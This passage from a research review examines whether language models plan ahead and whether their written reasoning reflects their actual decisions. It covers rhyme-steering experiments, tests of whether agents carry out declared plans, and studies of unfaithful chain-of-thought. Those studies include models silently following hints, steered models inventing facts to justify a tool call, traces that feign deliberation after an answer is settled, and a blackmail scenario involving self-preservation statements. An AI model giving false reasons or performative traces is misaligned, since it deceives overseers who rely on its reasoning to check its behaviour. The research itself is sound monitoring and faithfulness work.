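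Hanna and Ameisen also returned to Dong and colleagues' experiment, in which probes predicted the animal in a story from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. They replaced those states at every layer with the ones from a prompt that led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and kept the original animal in most. They add that the sentences hardly prepare for the animal anyway, since a "small, curious" creature could be almost anything. The state that the probe read clearly did not determine the animal, though the model could still have stored its choice elsewhere in the prompt.

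### Implicit planning in 23 models

Maar and colleagues conclude more positively that implicit planning is a universal mechanism in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the hidden states from 85 first lines to make steering vectors, then tested these on 20 other lines with 50 samples each. They steered at a single position and layer, and reported the best combination for each model.

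In nearly every model, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. For example, without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

When the first line and the last word of the second line were removed, every model still completed ordinary second lines with the original rhyme more often than chance. The models completed steered lines with the target rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one.

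Maar and colleagues also asked questions whose answer could be "an eye" or "a heart". In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" at the end of the question made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often, before it had written the noun. When the question strongly suggested one answer, steering had only a partial effect on the noun. They attribute this to the model spreading the answer over several positions.

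Their evidence is mainly about kinds of ending rather than specific words. Steering between the words "night" and "light" changed the probability of either by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words may appear only in larger models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Why the results seem to conflict

One paper finds planning in every model it tested, another finds a planning site in only one of 14 models, and a third finds little planning in verse. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each paper tested.

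| Study | Where it changed the hidden states in couplets | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break, separately | The ending | The line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The ending, and whether the new middle makes the new rhyme likelier than the old middle does | The ending changes, but the new middle hardly helps |
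| Maar and colleagues | The best position for each model, usually the last word | The ending, and whether the middle leads to the rhyme without the first line | Both, in all 23 models |

The papers agree on the positions where steering works. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works strongly only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, the second of which Ma and Rui didn't test. Steering at the last word works in almost every model, but it is weaker evidence of a plan because it may only change the word the model has to rhyme with.

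The disagreement about the middle is harder to resolve, because both papers include Qwen3 models. Maar and colleagues hide the first line, so even a slight hint in the middle can raise the chance of the right rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen make a stricter comparison by keeping the first line in view and testing whether the new middle does better than the old one. A well-prepared middle still had plenty of room to help, because steering often failed to produce the new rhyme. But they chose the steering features using a rule that, by their own account, misses many relevant ones, so they may have transferred only part of the rhyme.

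Many words that rhyme with "light", such as "night" and "bright", share a theme, so a steering vector made from them in the other study probably carries some imagery along with the sound. The model could write "bathed in a golden" because of that imagery, without having prepared for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues balanced their lines so that no single word dominated, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

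Open models of this size probably do prepare for a rhyme, but mostly over the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that account for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples, and these heads mostly affect the text towards the end of the line. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's account, in which the model finds the rhyme late and sometimes sets up a short phrase for it. A temporal explanation given at the line break could therefore include the sound the line will end in, but usually not a claim that the model is choosing its first words to reach that sound.

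### From one word to a chain of steps

In all of these experiments, the planned item is a single word or sound between two and roughly ten tokens ahead. The researchers chose tasks in which grammar or rhyme ties an earlier word to a later one. A reasoning trace may run for thousands of tokens, and few of its steps are tied together so tightly. None of the three studies of open models intervened on a reasoning trace. Ma and Rui say multi-step reasoning still needs to be tested, and Hanna and Ameisen kept to simple tasks because Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with harder ones.

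Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model evidently used Texas to reach its answer, but it worked out Texas while producing the next word, so this is evidence of reasoning within a single step, not of a plan for a later one. Arghal and colleagues' maze experiment did involve a sequence of actions, but swapping the hidden states that seemed to contain the plan did not change the moves.

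Maar and colleagues ran a small test with arithmetic that resembles the pen problem. In one question, Gemma3 27B read that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had to continue "Now there" with "are 3". Steering such questions towards the answer 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On the keys question, the figures were 93% and 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1" next, so the steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb.

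They take this as suggestive evidence of a plan, but the evidence is thin. The test set had only ten questions for each answer, and steering had a far stronger effect on one question than on average. By contrast, when steered in the opposite direction, the model switched to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed its answer to 3. In those cases, steering changed the verb without replacing the number the verb was supposed to depend on.

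A causal test on a real trace would need two problems that look alike but lead to different methods. A model might solve $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ by factoring, and $x^2 - 5x + 5 = 0$, which has no whole-number solutions, by the quadratic formula. Researchers could make a steering vector from many equations of each type and apply it at the end of the second question. If the model then began looking for two numbers that multiply to 5 and add to −5, both its method and its preparatory steps would have changed.

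Even that result could have another explanation. The vector might make the model treat the equation as one that factors easily, and the model could then choose each line on that basis without representing any later line. The "fright" and "fear" example has the same difficulty, because changing the last word changes the problem as well as the plan. The experiment would be more convincing if the vector had its effect after the model had processed the whole equation, and only at a position where a probe could decode the method, and if the model still described the equation correctly when asked.

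### Hidden states that the model wouldn't reach by itself

Every intervention creates a combination of hidden states that ordinary text doesn't produce. After a patch at the line break, one hidden state carries the rhyme for "fear" while the states just before it still carry "fright". Steering can move hidden states even further from those that ordinary text produces. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features of a new rhyme by seven and those of the old one by minus three. Too much steering made some models write the chosen word where it didn't fit, or write only that word.

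A successful intervention shows what a model does when someone puts it in a certain state, which may differ from what it does without intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably not have planned for "green" after a line about a carrot without the injection of that word. The injection shows that the model can write towards a word, but not how often it normally does so. Ma and Rui raise this doubt about their own main result, and say that further experiments are needed to establish whether Gemma-3-27B reads the rhyme from the line break in normal use.

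As controls, Ma and Rui overwrote the state at the last word with zeros or with the state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither control produced the other rhyme more than occasionally, so disruption alone can't explain the effect of a patch there. They didn't run these controls at the line break.

Removing information from an otherwise normal run tests more directly whether the model depends on it. Maar and colleagues did this in Gemma3 27B by preventing later tokens from attending to the last word, the line break or both. When both were blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. When only one was blocked, it still rhymed, and its lines still led up to the rhyme, though not quite as well as before. The state at the line break can determine the rhyme, as Ma and Rui found, but the model can also rhyme without it.

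This kind of redundancy makes negative results hard to interpret. If a model keeps the same information in two places, changing one copy may have no effect even though the model normally uses both. The redundancy is much greater in a reasoning trace, because the question stays in the prefix and the model often restates its aims.

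## Whether the written reasoning states the plan

When a trace opens with "First find the total, then take away 9", a reader can see the plan without using a probe. Such statements are common enough that *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which sorts the sentences of traces into categories, separates those that set up future steps, such as "Let me write that out step by step", from those that calculate or confirm a result. If these statements were reliable, they would be the easiest temporal explanations to obtain.

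### What an announcement can be

Suppose a model starts on a quadratic equation by writing "First I will factor, then check." This sentence could be the plan itself, if the model later factors because those words are in its prefix. It could be a record of a plan, if the hidden states already represented factoring and the model would have factored without writing it. Or it could just be a common way to begin a solution. R1 learned from conversational examples of reasoning, so it may write some announcements only because people write that way.

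Each possibility predicts a different result. If the sentence is the plan, replacing it should change the method. If it's a record, a probe should detect the method before the model writes the sentence, and deleting the sentence should make little difference. If it's only a habit of style, the model should be no more likely to take the announced steps after writing the sentence than without it. A sentence that records a plan can also act as one, because it joins the prefix and can influence everything after it.

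### Where the written steps are needed

The case for trusting a trace is strongest on tasks that a model can't do in a single pass. If a calculation has too many consecutive steps, the model has to work through it in written tokens, so the later steps must depend on the earlier tokens. The Tele-Lens results on parity fit this argument, since the probe couldn't detect the answer until the model had counted every digit.

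In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested when a model's answer stops changing. They ended the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In the pen problem, a model might answer 36 from the question alone, then 39 after "4 × 12 = 48" and after every later sentence. They tested four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often the answer never changed, starting with the one given before any reasoning.

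| Task | Never changed, Qwen3-4B | Range across all models and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 87–99% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 50–68% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 54–88% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19% | 8–31% |

Datta and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. A plain average of the four tasks gives 43%, or 37% if brief reversals don't count, so the 32% presumably comes from weighting the tasks differently. Any average also hides the main pattern, which is that the models could usually choose a tool without reasoning, but changed their answers 69–92% of the time in mathematics, as we would expect from the argument for relying on the trace.

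Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after its answer last changed. Datta and colleagues see much of this text as redundant, and they could cut about 500 tokens per query with an accuracy loss of less than 2%. But some of it may have been useful checking, because a check that would have caught a mistake still leaves a correct answer unchanged.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) studied only mathematics problems that the model failed in at least four of five attempts without written reasoning. The researchers cut each trace off at the point where it was enough to produce the answer, then removed as many sentences as they could while the model still answered correctly at least four times in five. On average, between 18% and 31% of the sentences remained, depending on the model and dataset. The models therefore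 needed some of the written reasoning but could still answer correctly without most of it.

Models also don't always write the steps that a task needs. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them, the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In some of these, the model described counting without doing any, and in others it endorsed a number that had appeared before the counting began. These failures are compatible with the case for the trace, since a model that skips necessary steps should usually fail.

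However, the argument applies more to results than to announcements of planned steps. To subtract 9 from 48, a model may need "48" in its text, but it doesn't need "then I will take away 9", because the question already mentions the 9 pens.

### How often models do what they announce

Language models almost always take the next action they announce. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play Texas Hold'em and compared each stated decision with the move that followed. When the models wrote their decisions inside a special tag, the two differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang extracted the decisions from ordinary text instead, the apparent mismatch rate was 22–26%, mostly because of extraction errors.

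*AURAL* (2026) reports a similar test on 300 dialogue examples in which the reasoning includes a plan for the reply. An automatic judge found that 91.3% of replies carried out the plan fully. For plans paired with a random reply from another dialogue, the figure was 6.0%, so the plans were too specific to fit just any reply. But a plan written to fit a finished reply would also pass this test.

Plans that extend further ahead do worse. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), models played the strategy game Civilization VI, which can last more than 300 turns. The models kept a diary and were asked to plan concrete actions for the next 5 to 10 turns. A sample entry includes plans to finish off an enemy on turn 88 and found a city on turn 89, which is the kind of dated forecast a temporal explanation should provide.

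The researchers checked 142 such commitments from 13 games by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each commitment scored 1 if the model carried it out and 0.5 if it partly did. The average score was 41% within 5 turns, 58% within 10 and 63% within 20, which means many of the actions came late or not at all. A language model did the scoring, and its labels matched a researcher's on 92 of 100 commitments.

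Andrews and colleagues point out that this score can't separate neglect from sensible replanning. A model may have good reason to abandon a planned city if an enemy takes the site. Models also failed to "check victory progress" after committing to do so, which is harder to excuse because it takes a single query. In both cases, a reader who used the diary to predict what the model would do would have been misled.

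Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, set a stricter standard. They had three models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as faithful only if the model carried out every planned step in the stated order, though it could take other actions in between. The share of runs that met this standard ranged from 12% (Gemma-4-26B repairing software) to 68% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash on simulated websites). Models followed longer plans much less often. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 32% of plans with four or five steps but only 4% of those with more than ten.

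These figures can be low even if each announced step is fairly reliable. If a model had an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step in order, it would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time. The figures may also include errors like those in Wang's extraction, because a program matched the steps to the actions by fixed rules.

| Study | What the model announced | How often it followed |
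|---|---|---|
| Wang | Its next move in poker | About 99% of moves |
| *AURAL* | The content of its next reply | 91% of replies, fully |
| Andrews and colleagues | Actions over the next 5 to 10 turns | Score of 58% within 10 turns |
| Oota and colleagues | A complete plan, in order | 12–68% of runs |

The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern is plausible, because a longer plan gives more time for circumstances to change and for the model to lose track of it. Only the dialogue test includes a baseline, which we need to tell how informative an announcement is. For example, a model might check 90% of its results after writing "then I will check". That announcement is very informative if the model otherwise checks 20% of its results, but adds almost no information if it otherwise checks 88%. None of the four studies measures how often announcements in mathematical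 traces come true.

### Whether changing an announcement changes what follows

Bogdan and colleagues' resampling experiment is the closest test on a mathematical trace. In it, a sentence announcing a count of the 4s made that count much more likely to follow. In the blackmail scenario, sentences that formed a plan affected the outcome, but Macar and colleagues found that inserting or removing statements about self-preservation had little effect.

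Plans supplied by someone else also change models' behaviour. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four models repaired software under eight variations of a plan. A standard plan helped, and periodic reminders reduced departures from it. A poor plan was worse than no plan. The models clearly used the text, but they are trained to follow instructions, so they may treat a supplied plan differently from one they write themselves.

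*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes a system in which a base model writes most of a solution and a reasoning model takes over at selected tokens. Planning tokens made up 1.9% of the base model's text but 33.3% of the tokens the reasoning model took over. The paper concludes that correcting a few planning commitments can steer the long calculations that follow. These percentages alone don't establish that, because two thirds of the tokens the reasoning model took over weren't planning tokens and may have contributed to the improvement.

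A written plan might also influence a model only briefly. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B for a plan during household tasks in ALFWorld. They replayed the same actions with the plan removed from the history and compared the hidden states from the two runs just before each action. The cosine distance between them was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

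The title overstates what this result supports. The two histories also differed in length, and the model's later thoughts could restore parts of the plan to the history it had been removed from. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead of shrinking. Mehta and Datta themselves warn that a smaller difference doesn't mean the model has forgotten the plan.

In a separate experiment, deleting older messages to save space reduced the share of successful runs from 57% to 22%. Keeping the plan but deleting the rest gave 21%. The agent evidently needed other information from its history more than it needed the plan, or couldn't use the plan without that information.

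A direct test would use equations that a model can solve either by factoring or by the quadratic formula. Researchers would replace "I will factor" with "I will use the formula" and count how often the model then used each method. The replacement would ideally come from the model's own samples, because models more often ignore handwritten sentences. None of the experiments above runs this test, although someone may have done so elsewhere. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) edits steps inside mathematical traces. In one of its interventions, another model writes the next step, but that model is instructed to write a step towards the correct solution, so the intervention doesn't test the effect of announcing a different method.

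### Decisions that come before the reasoning

A model can correctly announce its next step and still give a false reason for it. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in answers and single choices.

The early tests date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* showed that models can follow a cue in the prompt and leave it out of their explanation. Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested reasoning by intervening on its text, and inspired the way Datta and colleagues cut traces short. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that even models trained to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often failed to mention misleading hints that had influenced their answers.

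In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to detect such cases before the model wrote anything. They gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion. If a model answered A without the hint and B when the hint favoured B, they called its reasoning *motivated*. They used only traces that didn't mention the hint, and trained probes on the hidden states just before the reasoning began.

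The probes scored between 65% and 82% on AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind. Guessing scores 50%. On the narrower task of separating motivated answers from those the model would have given anyway, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano after it read the whole trace, and probes applied at the end of the trace did better.

These results show that the influence of a hint is partly predictable in advance, but not that the model has already chosen its answer. A model is probably easier to sway on questions it finds hard, so a probe could predict motivated reasoning by detecting difficulty. The comparison also favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. A text-only predictor trained on the same examples would have been a fairer baseline. Mirtaheri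 and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use affect the answer.

They also tested how well a probe could identify the hinted option at different points in Qwen's reasoning. In one set of questions, accuracy was 99% at the start, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model may therefore return to the hint when it's about to answer instead of carrying the hinted answer through the whole trace. It can do this because the hint stays in the prompt.

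*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) studied a model's choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. It tested two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Linear probes predicted the choice before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.90 for each model on each benchmark. But the prompt lists the available tools, and when none of them fits the request, the choice is usually clear from the prompt alone. The study reports no text-only baseline to rule out that the probes relied on this.

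The researchers also steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

When a user asked to "play baby Shark", Qwen3-4B originally wrote that its only tool was for setting the volume and that it couldn't play the song. After steering, it wrote that the user might want the volume tool, then set the volume to 100. Two language models judged how the reasoning changed when steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. They agreed in 58 cases, and in 53 of these the trace included invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

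This is good evidence that a trace can contain false reasons for a choice that has another cause. It's weaker evidence that the decision came before the reasoning, because Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the vector throughout the reasoning as well as to the prompt. On When2Call, steering towards a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned and only 29% when it answered directly. The written reasoning may therefore have helped cause the new decision, perhaps because each biased sentence made the next one more likely.

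In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared whether a model had internally committed to an answer with whether its trace showed that commitment, across nine models and seven benchmarks. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the model had already settled on its answer, by the paper's measure, but kept writing as if it were still deliberating.

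A model's announcements are better evidence of what it will do next than of why. These studies don't show that the announced steps are false. A model that has settled on 39 can still announce that it will multiply and then subtract, and then do so. In the steered example, the trace correctly announced a call to the volume tool but gave a false reason for it. Wang found a similar pattern in poker, where models nearly always made the move they had stated, but their stated decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning.

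### What readers get wrong

*State over Tokens* mainly argues that a trace may mislead someone who reads it as ordinary English, even if the model depends on that trace. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) also argues against treating these tokens as a record of thinking.

Levy and colleagues also tested readers in 2025 and found that people misjudge which steps in a trace depend on which. Suppose a model writes "4 × 12 = 48", checks it with "12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48", and then subtracts 9. The model might get "48" from the addition, or from either line if the other is missing, but most readers would assume that the subtraction depends on the multiplication and that the addition only confirms the result.

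Language models make similar mistakes when they read traces. Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether a model needed a given step to reach its answer. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the model's hidden states were right at least 80% of the time. The labels came partly from a measure of influence inside the model, which may have favoured the probes, although the researchers also ran a control with other labels.

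They also had Gemini choose which steps to remove from a trace. For every model and dataset, this left more text than trying to remove steps in random order. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the random-order method tried removing every step and took much longer. Still, Gemini did a poor job of finding the steps the model could do without, even though it is a capable model and had the full text.

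Results from Levy, Goldberg and Stickland's trained forecasters suggest that the tokens may contain more information than readers get from them. Readers may not notice what they miss. Participants in Towers's survey were poor judges of their own understanding, and a fluent trace that begins "First I will" probably makes readers more confident than a chart of expected rewards does.
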